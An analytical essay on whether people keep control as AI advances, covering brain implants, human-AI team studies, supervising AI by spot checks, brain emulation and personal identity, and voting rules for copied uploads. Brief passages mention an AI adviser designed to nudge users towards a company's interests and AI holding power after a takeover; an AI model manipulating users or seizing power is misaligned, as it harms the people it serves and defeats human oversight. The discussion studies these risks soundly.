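Their estimate has critics. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which carries most of a person's information. This is a good reason to expect more from implants that control robotic limbs, but a weaker one to expect more for the merged trader, whose decisions are deliberate. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks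 "airtight".

Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics makes a different complaint in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He imagines a game in which a player sees a picture of a cat or a dog and throws a basketball through the left or right hoop. Each picture calls for only one bit of decision, but the fun comes from aiming, throwing and watching the ball. Angle concludes that paralysed people need rich connections even if decisions are slow, and that an AI copilot that does most of the moving reduces their agency. His company sells such connections, but he has a point about what acting is like. That point is no reason to think a better implant would make anyone decide faster.

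*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) leaves open whether the brain forms plans faster than people can express them. Existing measurements cannot rule this out because they all come from people acting through ordinary bodies. But even with a device that read those plans, a person would need time to choose a word and confirm it, since several candidates can be active in her brain at once, including some she would reject. A device that skipped this step would be faster only because it produced words before she had decided what to say.

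The number of bits in a decision also doesn't measure its importance. A verdict of guilty or not guilty carries at most one bit. A slow thinker can therefore have enormous influence if others have to wait for her answer.

### What became of human-computer teams

Chess players were among the first to try working with machines that could beat them. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computers. A month later they played a match in which both could consult computers, and drew 3–3. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' better way of working with the machines.

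That advantage has mostly disappeared. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. Correspondence players, who are allowed to use programs, still choose openings and decide which positions to study in depth, but nearly all games between the best players end in draws.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern in 2024, when they combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Teams generally did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than AI alone when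 the AI was better. AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since then, so teams would probably do worse than AI alone more often now.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest that people working with AI do no better than the AI alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors to make difficult decisions about treating patients. The doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher than those who did not, but only about as high as GPT-4 alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested 1,298 members of the public on medical scenarios. Language models that received the full details named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, while people who consulted the same models did so in under 35% of cases, partly because they gave the models incomplete information.

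Programming is harder to judge. The research organisation METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they thought it had made them faster. In February 2026 it reported signs that newer tools sped them up, but it could no longer measure the effect well because many programmers refused to do some tasks without AI. METR compared programmers with and without AI, so its results do not show how much the programmers added to what AI could do alone.

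The models in these studies were weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Some of the failures came from poor teamwork, which better design could fix. People who had learned to give a model the right details would have done much better in Bean's test, but they would have been approaching the model's own score rather than beating it.

### Setting aims and leaving the work to AI

Chess has a fixed aim, so the chess teams only tested whether people could help achieve it. Elsewhere somebody has to choose the aim, and people could keep that role after AI takes over the work. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could direct a robot with a few words, such as a request for a sip of beer. niplav describes a version for merged people, in which an AI presents possible outcomes, the person signals how much she likes each one, and the AI looks for ways to bring about the ones she likes most.

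Having a person set aims that each cover many tasks largely avoids the speed problem. If she takes ten seconds to set an aim that covers 1,000 tasks, she adds only 0.01 seconds to each, raising the time per task from 0.9 to 0.91 seconds. But at 10 bits a second, she supplies only about 100 bits, or a tenth of a bit per task. The AI decides everything else, so she is in control only if it decides as she would wish and she can find out when it doesn't.

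Checking a small sample of the results adds only a little time. Suppose she spends ten seconds on each of 10 results out of the 1,000. The average rises to 1.01 seconds per task, about 12% slower than AI alone. If the AI had misunderstood her aim in 5% of the tasks, those ten checks would have a 40% chance of catching at least one misunderstanding. After ten batches and 100 checks, the chance would be over 99%. Some markets might tolerate work that is 12% slower, but few would tolerate work that is 12 times slower.

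The checks are useless if she cannot recognise a bad result, and Milford's medical decisions would be hard for anyone to check. Better displays could help. According to *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for dividing work between people and AI, a person can convey at most about 20 bits a second to an AI by speaking, but communication from the AI to the person has much more room to improve, because a good diagram conveys far more per second than prose.

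The AI might also influence her aims, because it rules out some outcomes when it chooses which ones to show her. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, warn that a company could design an AI adviser to nudge users towards its own interests. They also describe two proposals for advisers on moral questions. One would work out what a person's stated values imply. The other would question her, as Socrates might, until she had thought the matter through. The questioning would take longer, but she would be more likely to end up with aims she had examined.

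A person has real control if she sets aims, checks results and can change course, but only nominal control if she picks from the options the AI offers and never looks at what happens next. She doesn't need an implant in either case, since a telephone can carry 10 bits a second. She also keeps her place because she owns the money or holds the office, and no longer because she improves the work. That is a weaker position than the one Musk hopes for, and it does not restore the dependence on human work that Kulveit and colleagues consider so important.

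### Changing the brain as well as connecting it

Implants might also improve the brain itself. niplav suggests that people could hold about 11 items in mind at once instead of 7, or send each other complicated ideas without having to explain them. Buterin also supports genetic engineering to make people more intelligent. Of all the replies to Milford, improving the brain most clearly preserves control, because people still do the judging and do it better.

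A merged person would struggle to improve enough to keep up with AI. Jiang points out that mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume but have rhythms of similar frequencies, possibly because the brain has to keep time with muscles, which work at similar speeds in all mammals. A brain that formed intentions hundreds of times faster would be working far outside the conditions it evolved for. Skills would also be hard to install, because a pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would not fit another person's hands, muscles and habits.

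Engineers could replace slow parts of the brain with fast hardware, but a person who had replaced enough of it would be closer to an upload than to a merged human. A modest improvement, such as a better memory, might be more useful to someone who sets an AI's aims and supervises it, because they would notice more of its mistakes.

### Reserving decisions for people

Governments could also require that a person make certain decisions, even if AI could make them faster. No one bound by the rule could then gain an advantage by leaving people out. This works best where no outsider can offer a faster substitute. Criminal courts, for example, don't lose cases to faster courts abroad. Stock exchanges and armies have rivals, so a rule that slows them down will be harder to keep. Where such a rule holds, it protects unmodified people as well as merged ones, which weakens the case for merging.

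But a rule can keep a person in her job without making her decide anything. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report. If the figures are right, the doctors had the authority to refuse to sign any of these rejections, but at 10 bits a second they could have taken in only about 12 bits of information on each patient, less than three words of English contain.

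To preserve control, a rule would have to require a person's signature and also protect the time and information she needs to decide. It might set a minimum time for each review, require her to give reasons, and make public how often reviewers overturn the AI. Merged reviewers would make such a rule harder to write, because an implant might go through a file in a second and produce a recommendation that felt like the reviewer's own opinion. If the law required only a human decision, the AI's recommendation would pass as one.

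## Is an uploaded person the same person, and a human one?

A law that reserves decisions for people would eventually have to specify whether an upload can make those decisions. That depends on whether the upload is conscious, whether it is the same person as the one whose brain it emulates, and whether it is human. These questions can have different answers. For example, a conscious upload might be a new person, just as an identical twin is a different person from her sister.

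### How to emulate a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

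Emulating a brain takes five steps:

1. Preserve the brain. Scientists record as much of its activity as they can during life, then fix the brain after death with chemicals that hold its structure in place.
2. Scan it. They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
3. Reconstruct the wiring. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
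4. Simulate the activity. A program gives each neuron a rule for when to fire. In one simple version, incoming signals raise a neuron's voltage, the voltage leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if it crosses a threshold.
5. Check the result. Researchers compare the model's predictions with recordings they did not use to build it, or give it a simulated body and see whether it behaves like the animal.

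The first step assumes that memories survive when brain activity stops, and good evidence supports this. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity ceases, and *Structural brain preservation* notes that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. But those patients' own brains start working again, and reading memories out of a dead brain is much harder.

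### How far the work has come

Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and those for mice and humans date from 2025.

| | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | Reproduce some basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Walk and groom in a simulated body |
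| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ out of more than 420 | Parts of the cortex, with some wiring inferred |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Human-scale tests with simplified neurons |

Research on emulating brains has advanced the most with flies in 2026. In March the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections. A human upload with the same defect could not learn the name of anyone it met after the scan. In September Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map so far.

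Mammal brains cost far more to map. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that correcting the traced wiring would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. AI has since made the corrections much cheaper. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells.

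The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a different plan, which is to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. It also reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Such a model could predict a brain's activity very well and still be only a simulation if it did not reproduce the causes of that activity.

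### What the wiring leaves out

Researchers published a map of the wiring between the nematode worm's 300 neurons in 1986, but the map was evidently not enough to simulate the animal. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* describes more than 25 years of attempts with little success.

A connectome shows that one neuron connects to another, but electron microscopy reveals little about which chemical the first neuron releases, which receptors the second has, or how readily the second fires. The map also omits the hormones and other molecules that change how whole groups of neurons behave, and the rules by which connections strengthen or weaken with experience. Modellers have to estimate all of this, and two models with identical wiring can behave differently. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) therefore argues for mapping molecules as well as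 wiring, starting with the worm.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much detail about a brain is needed to capture a person's memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 33 from a list of experts on memory traces and 279 who had contributed to a neuroscience conference. Of these, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly, not of finer molecular details. But 45.6% agreed that a static map of an entire brain, including its molecules, would in principle make it possible to read out a specific memory, while 32.1% disagreed.

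Respondents' median estimate was a 40% chance that scientists could in theory use an animal's preserved brain to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% if scientists had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells. On the easier question of whether a preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75% rather than near the median.

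The median respondent gave a 50% chance of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and a 10% chance of a human by 2075. Only 12% of the memory experts and 7% of the conference group responded, so the sample may be unrepresentative. Respondents answered in autumn 2024, and better AI tools for tracing neurons could make emulation possible sooner than they expected.

### Would an upload be conscious?

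Even an accurate emulation of a human brain might not be conscious. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two camps. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious, while functionalists think anything with the right organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He points out that nobody knows how neurons produce experience either, so not knowing how silicon could do it is no special reason to doubt that it can.

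His main argument imagines **gradual uploading**, in which tiny devices replace a man's neurons one at a time. Each device does exactly what the old neuron did, so the man behaves exactly as he would have done anyway. Chalmers considers three things that could happen to his consciousness:

- It could vanish suddenly. Then replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would at some point turn a fully conscious man into an unconscious one, which seems very unlikely.
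- It could fade. Then at some stage he might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the sunset was red. He would be reasoning normally but be badly wrong about his own experience.
- It could remain throughout. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible, and it would make the finished upload conscious.

The argument assumes that a device can copy everything relevant that a neuron does, and Chalmers admits that the argument fails if a computer cannot simulate some of it. The man's own reports cannot show whether he is still conscious, since he would insist that he was fine even if all experience had gone. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a person could be so mistaken about his own mind. Some people are, such as patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see. But they also walk into furniture, whereas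 the man in Chalmers's example would function perfectly.

The philosopher Susan Schneider is much more doubtful. "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you," she told Nautilus, and she called uploading suicide. In a longer essay for the same magazine, she is more careful, claiming only that if AI cannot be conscious, replacing the relevant parts of a brain with chips would end a person's conscious life. This conditional claim is easier to defend, because no test can settle whether an AI is conscious.

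Chalmers predicts that the public will stop worrying once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally. He is probably right about what people will believe, but these friends and relatives would behave normally whether or not they were conscious.

### The case that Dave survives

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself. The duplicate would have the same kind of experiences, but if somebody killed Chalmers, the duplicate's survival would be no use to him. The right organisation might therefore be enough for consciousness but not for identity.

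Philosophers have several theories about what makes someone the same person over time. On biological theories, a person survives only if their brain or body does, so an upload would not be the same person. An upload might be the same person on psychological theories, which require memories, intentions and other mental states to continue in the right way.

Chalmers argues for survival by imagining a man called Dave. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that work identically, so after 100 months none of the original is left. Replacing 1% doesn't seem enough to turn Dave into someone else, and if he is the same person after each month, he is the same person at the end. This is another sorites argument, so one could reply that Dave survives a little less with each operation. Chalmers finds that hard to accept, partly because the brain's ordinary replacement of its own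 matter might then be slowly killing everyone.

Chalmers then imagines faster uploads. If Dave would survive an upload that took years, he should survive one that took hours, and then minutes or seconds. That leads to **destructive uploading**, in which technicians destroy the brain and start a complete copy. It's hard to say how fast the upload would have to be for Dave to die. A sceptic can reply that a slow upload, unlike an instant one, passes through a series of working brains, part neuron and part circuit, each continuing the one before. Chalmers considers this the sceptic's best reply. His instincts favour survival, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading and would happily choose the gradual kind.

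Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, think this preference is a mistake because the two methods affect identity in the same way. If so, people who trust gradual replacement should trust copying too. But a sceptic could accept the equivalence and conclude that both methods kill the person.

### When the original lives on

Suppose a company scans Dave's brain without harming him and activates the upload. Chalmers calls the two resulting people BioDave and DigiDave. Both remember entering the scanner, and both believe they are Dave. If both were right, they would be the same person, because two things that are identical to a third are identical to each other. But BioDave can be eating while DigiDave is not, so they cannot both be Dave. BioDave's claim is at least as good as DigiDave's, since he still has Dave's body and brain.

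This is a problem for destructive uploading. If DigiDave is not Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how killing the original could make him Dave. Some philosophers accept that it could, because they think a person continues as whoever is most closely connected to them. On this view, if BioDave choked to death during the scan, DigiDave would be Dave, although nothing about DigiDave would be different.

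Schneider takes a similar case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour that could kill him at any moment, so he pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The android will receive his legal identity and possessions, while the man left in his old body will live out his days on the moon. Jake lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when a doctor tells him he can come out, he finds that he is still in his old body and still dying.

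Schneider uses this against **patternism**, the view that a person is the pattern of computation in their brain. The android and the man have the same pattern, but only one of them can be Jake. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. The man did, because he walked into the laboratory and out again, while the android simply appeared somewhere else. She says this requirement would rule out every kind of uploading, but it would allow devices to replace Jake's neurons one by one inside his skull. He would never leave his path, so she would need a different objection to that kind of uploading.

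Carboncopies, a foundation that supports brain emulation research, reasonably asks why the original's judgment should count for more than the upload's. Jake's dismay shows that the man in the scanner did not become the android, but if Sawyer had told the android's story first, readers would have met someone who remembered lying down in the scanner and getting up cured.

### Parfit: survival without identity

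Chalmers thinks that defenders of uploading can best answer this case with an idea from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined surgeons putting the two halves of a person's brain into different bodies, so that two people wake up with her memories and character. If only one half had survived, most people would say that she had survived. It would be strange to say that she died because the other operation succeeded too. But she can't be identical to both people. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, rather than identity. R is roughly the continuation of a person's memories, intentions and character, and a person can have that relation to two people at once.

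If Parfit is right, Dave can give up the claim that DigiDave is Dave without losing anything he should care about. Someone inside Jake's scanner would find this hard to believe, and Parfit admitted that he did too. The view is also less comforting the longer BioDave lives after the scan. If he died a week later, DigiDave would remember nothing of that week.

Suppose Dave were a senator and his upload existed alongside him. Both could stand in Relation R to the man who was elected, and both would remember winning, but the voters chose only one senator. Parfit's theory gives no reason to prefer either of them, and Chalmers acknowledges that it raises uncomfortable questions about their rights. The Senate would need some other rule, perhaps that the seat stays with the original body or that Dave must choose a successor before the scan. Parfit's view is therefore more useful to someone deciding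 whether to upload than to a state deciding who holds an office.

Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract thing, like a novel, and not a particular object, like one printed copy. Dave could then have many instances, as a novel has many copies. That would make him easy to preserve, but it would not settle the dispute over the seat, because a particular instance has to cast the vote.

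In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, most philosophers who answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation thought the person would die. Of about 1,000 respondents, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18.4% gave some other answer. They were less negative about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, which 35.2% called survival and 40.1% called death, so some apparently object more to running on a computer than to being copied. The question did not distinguish gradual from instant uploading. It also did not separate consciousness from identity, so a philosopher who answered "death" might still think the upload would be a new conscious person.

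### A new person, but perhaps a human one

If DigiDave is Dave, he is human by the descent criterion, because he was once a man with a body. If he is someone new, the answer is less obvious, because he has never been human in any other form and would have to count as born of humans to qualify.

That stretches the word "born", but there is a case for it. A child inherits half her genes from each parent, and DigiDave inherits Dave's memories, habits and sense of humour. He is much closer to a human being than a machine designed from scratch is. But the diary-trained model also comes from one particular person, and few people would call it that person's child. The difference is that DigiDave, as an emulation, has inherited the workings of a human mind, while the language model, as a simulation, has inherited only some of what a mind produced. The species criterion and Finneron-Burns's requirement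 of a human body both exclude DigiDave, whether or not he counts as "born".

So an upload in power could be a human who has kept power, or a new human who has received it from someone else. If descent is what counts, humanity would not be disenfranchised in either case. But a new human would need a right to that power. An heir can receive a fortune through a will, but normally has to win another election to take over an elected office.

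The change could also happen without anybody intending it. Suppose the world's thousand most powerful people chose destructive uploading to keep their positions forever, and the majority in the survey are right. All thousand would be dead, and a thousand newcomers would hold their power while sincerely believing it had never changed hands.

Even if an upload were certainly the same person, they might be a worrying ruler. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the EA Forum, warns that an uploaded human could become very powerful by thinking fast and modifying their own mind, while being disconnected from humanity.

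### Can a simulation hold anyone's influence?

An unconscious simulation is a harder case. Suppose the founder of a company owns 51% of its voting shares. She trains an unconscious simulation of herself on her diaries, letters and recorded meetings, and her will tells the trustees to vote as it directs. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, explains that a simulation may treat the brain as a black box, and that many think first-person experience requires at least some of the causal processes inside the brain.

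In one way the influence is still hers, because she chose this arrangement, much as people have long used wills and trusts to direct money after their deaths. If she wrote constantly about keeping dividends low, a vote for low dividends carries out her instructions. But if the next vote is about moving the factory abroad, which she never discussed, the simulation will still produce an answer in her style, and nobody can ask her whether it is right.

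More records would help, but a diary can record only a little of what is in a brain. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate, everything a person expresses in 80 years of 16-hour days comes to about 2 gigabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a detailed scan of a human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about a trillion times as much, though most of that surely has nothing to do with the person's opinions. Chalmers is more hopeful, and thinks a superintelligent AI might rebuild somebody from videos, writings and brain scans.

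Even if the simulation is perfect and casts every vote as the founder would have, it isn't clear that she is the one voting. When one of two sisters who always agree about politics dies, the survivor's vote does not become the dead woman's. Predicting a person's choice is different from carrying it out. A good test of control over the brain-controlled wheelchair was how far the outcome changed when the user changed her mind. While the founder was alive, she could have changed her mind and corrected the simulation. After her death, it may respond to new events, but it can no longer respond to her. She still has real influence, as someone who wrote a constitution long ago does, but she can't decide new questions.

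Some of the remaining influence may belong to the trustees, or to the firm that maintains the software, if they can alter or overrule the simulation. If they can't, it belongs to the simulation in the same sense that an AI system could hold power after a takeover. Writers on AI risk do not usually require an AI to be conscious before they say it has power. By the descent criterion, though, this power should not count as part of humanity's influence, because it would not belong to any person.

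An unconscious emulation is harder to classify than the founder's simulation. If the biological theorists are right, DigiDave could have all the workings of Dave's mind and feel nothing. He would keep Dave's promises and refuse the same bribes, so he might serve Dave's voters just as well. Someone who accepts the value criterion might be content with that. But if every office-holder were like DigiDave and everyone else had lost their say, the world would be governed according to human values by office-holders who weren't aware of governing it.

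The common-law rule against perpetuities limits the power of the dead by restricting how far into the future an owner can tie up property. A similar limit on simulations would return the founder's votes to living people after a fixed number of years. Applying that limit to a conscious upload would be unjust, because she would lose her own vote. But a good enough simulation would protest against the limit in the same words as she would.

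## What happens to human control when people can be copied?

Even if everyone agreed that an upload was human and deserved a vote, she could make a thousand copies of herself before the next election. Nobody today can produce another adult with the same memories and training. Copying could still determine who earns money and who wins elections, and it might leave most people with no influence.

### Hanson's upload economy

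Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed account of a world where people can be copied. He calls uploads "ems", short for emulations. He assumes that ems are cheap to make and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applies standard economics.

His argument starts with copying. Suppose a firm trains one upload as a lawyer and copies her onto spare hardware. Each copy remembers the training and can start work at once, though the copies' experiences differ from then on.

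Copying then drives down wages. Suppose lawyers earn $100 an hour and an upload costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone who runs another copy gains $99 an hour, so firms keep making copies until competition lowers the wage to a little over $1. A single upload could try to keep her pay high by refusing to be copied again, but this would fail if rivals agreed to be copied. Hanson thinks almost all wages would fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. A person with a body could not live on that wage, though software might.

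Firms would also copy only the best workers. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, point out that if the best worker in a profession let anyone copy her, every employer might choose her, even if she were only 0.1% more effective than the second best. If people couldn't be copied, both would have jobs. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, equivalent to one in eight million people today.

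Finally, uploads could think faster than people. Hanson expects a typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. An upload running that fast would experience nearly three years in a day, and 82 years during a 30-day election campaign. If an unmodified minister took eight hours to answer an upload's proposal, the upload would experience the wait as eleven months.

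### Rich people without influence

Unmodified people would earn no wages in this world, but they might live comfortably on investments. Hanson expects the economy to double in a month or less. In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan complains that Hanson frightens readers by calling ordinary humans "sidelined" when his scenario would make them immensely prosperous.

Unmodified people could grow richer and still lose influence. Suppose they start with half of the world's wealth, the economy doubles every month, and their own wealth doubles every two months. After a year they would be 64 times richer but own less than 1% of everything. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, and they list Hanson's book as related work, although the winners in it began as humans. Unmodified people in the book lose influence because the economy no longer needs their work, which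 is the same reason Kulveit and colleagues give.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that a tiny share of resources could be enough for people to live very well. They consider giving humans 0.01% of all resources and leaving the rest to digital minds that get far more wellbeing from the same amount. If the economy had grown a millionfold, 0.01% would be 100 times the size of today's whole economy. They think ordinary people might find this almost as good as having everything. But they say the greater challenge is to stop the stronger side from later trampling the weaker one.

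Wealth might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept their historical frequency but happened at digital speed, nobody could expect to live through them all. An upheaval that came once a century in fast uploads' time would come about every five weeks in ordinary time.

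Hanson compares unmodified people to retirees, whom societies rarely rob or kill. The comparison is a little too comforting, because retirees can vote and younger voters expect to retire one day, whereas few uploads would expect to become unmodified humans.

### Thirteen doublings

Voting might not protect unmodified people if uploads could vote too. A million uploads with one vote each, doubling in number every month, would reach 8.192 billion after 13 months, enough to outvote eight billion people. Starting from a single upload, this would take 33 months, so strict limits on who could upload would not delay it for long.

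Hardware would delay it much more. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that one upload running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. At 20,000 each, all the world's AI hardware at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads. Running eight billion would take about four million times as much hardware, or 22 more doublings of the world's supply. Nobody could build that in 13 months today, though more efficient emulation would require fewer chips.

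Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary democratic principles would give a digital majority control of the government, including its rules on property and benefits. For example, if a state paid everyone the same basic income and digital minds kept multiplying, each payment would eventually be too small to keep a human alive. If the state instead spent the money wherever it bought the most life, it might pay for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's.

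Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist, so they don't rule out rights for software. They ask what rules people would accept if humans could multiply as easily as digital minds. If anyone could put garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would surely limit this, perhaps with a quota or by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. Shulman and Bostrom think similar limits on digital minds could then be fair too.

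### Three ways to count votes

Their 2023 paper says that once anyone can mass-produce minds to support a cause, societies must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds. Suppose ten of a country's 1,000 voters replace their bodies with uploads. Under the first two rules below, each of the ten runs 1,000 copies.

| Rule | Uploads' votes | Other people's votes | Uploads' share |
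|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 10,000 | 990 | 91% |
| One vote per original | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| One vote per copy, with at most ten copies per original | 100 | 990 | 9% |

**One vote per copy** treats every upload as a full citizen, but it lets people buy elections with hardware. A candidate could start a million copies of a loyal supporter before polling day and switch them off afterwards. Hanson, who calls uploads "ems", writes that "One em one vote works badly". He thinks weighting votes by speed could be feasible, with intrusive monitoring. This would stop a clan of copies from getting 1,000 votes by running 1,000 very slow copies for the price of one at normal speed. But if the cost of running an upload is proportional to its speed, people would still get votes in proportion to their spending on hardware. A typical upload in Hanson's scenario runs 1,000 times faster than an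 unmodified person, so it would have 1,000 times the vote.

**One vote per original** removes the reason to make copies for an election. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. This seems fair for a copy made last week, but much less fair for one who has lived apart for fifty years, with her own friends and opinions, and still has a thousandth of a vote. In the example, 10,000 people would live under a government chosen almost entirely by 990. Unmodified parents would also keep adding new voters, while uploads could not.

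A country could let copies earn a full vote with age, as children do, but it would have to decide whether to count calendar years or the years a copy experiences. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 18 years in less than a week. If the law required 18 calendar years, she would wait for what felt like 18,000.

**Limits on copying** would let every upload keep a full vote, but they would be hard to enforce. Hanson thinks they would need strong global coordination and surveillance. According to Gizmodo, he similarly argues that a place with a minimum wage for uploads would be at a disadvantage against places without one, and that businesses would evade the law with hidden copies. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor private computers. They suggest a digital inspector that searches a machine, reports any crime and forgets everything else. Whoever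 controlled the inspectors would have a great deal of power.

Having copies share the original's vote is probably the best rule for the first years, because nobody could gain an extra vote by hiding a copy. The rule would become less fair the longer the copies lived. No voting rule would stop a clan of copies from gaining influence through its money, speed or the offices its members held.

### Would copies act together?

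Ten thousand copies of one person would have more power if they agreed with one another. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A group could test its members' loyalty. It could also delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh copy of the same saved mind, so that no copy had time to change its views. Such a group might start a war that would destroy 90% of its members, since it could replace them afterwards.

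Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias). He points out that teams and firms already share values more closely than nations do, and sees no reason to expect uploads to differ so much that one group would take over the world. Replacing everyone with the same saved mind would also slow innovation, he argues, because copies who had learned different jobs could not easily combine what they knew. He thinks contracts and property rights would achieve most of the same cooperation with fewer drawbacks.

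Hanson's objection is strong against a single group that runs everything, but weaker against a large bloc of voters, which doesn't need anyone's self-sacrifice. If a million copies split only 60 to 40, they would still give one side a lead of 200,000 votes. Hanson himself expects uploads to trust their clans more than people trust their families, and shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics.

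### When minds join together

Copying turns one voter into many. Sotala and Valpola describe the opposite, coalescence, in which two or more brains would be connected so closely that each could eventually recall whatever the others knew. They compare this to reversing an operation that separates the two halves of a brain. About 200 to 250 million nerve fibres normally connect those halves, and Sotala and Valpola think joining two people would probably take at least millions of connections, far more than the 256 electrodes in Casey Harrell's speech implant.

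People might connect their brains directly or through an exocortex, an artificial extension that gradually becomes part of each person's brain. Uploads could connect more easily, because if a computer were already running the brains of Albert and Bob, adding a connection between their neurons might be no harder than adding one within Albert's brain.

People might want to merge their minds for practical reasons. An economist joined to a physicist could notice links between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Two allies who had fully merged could no longer betray each other. But people who merged would also lose their privacy, and an enemy might send a deliberately flawed mind to join a group and damage it.

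Sotala and Valpola use the name "Albob" for the person who results from merging the minds of Albert and Bob. If Albob has one vote, the pair loses a vote by merging. If he has two, one mind casts both. If he then splits into two people who each remember being Albert and being Bob, a rule of one vote per original person doesn't determine which of them inherits Albert's vote. The same problem affects debts and contracts.

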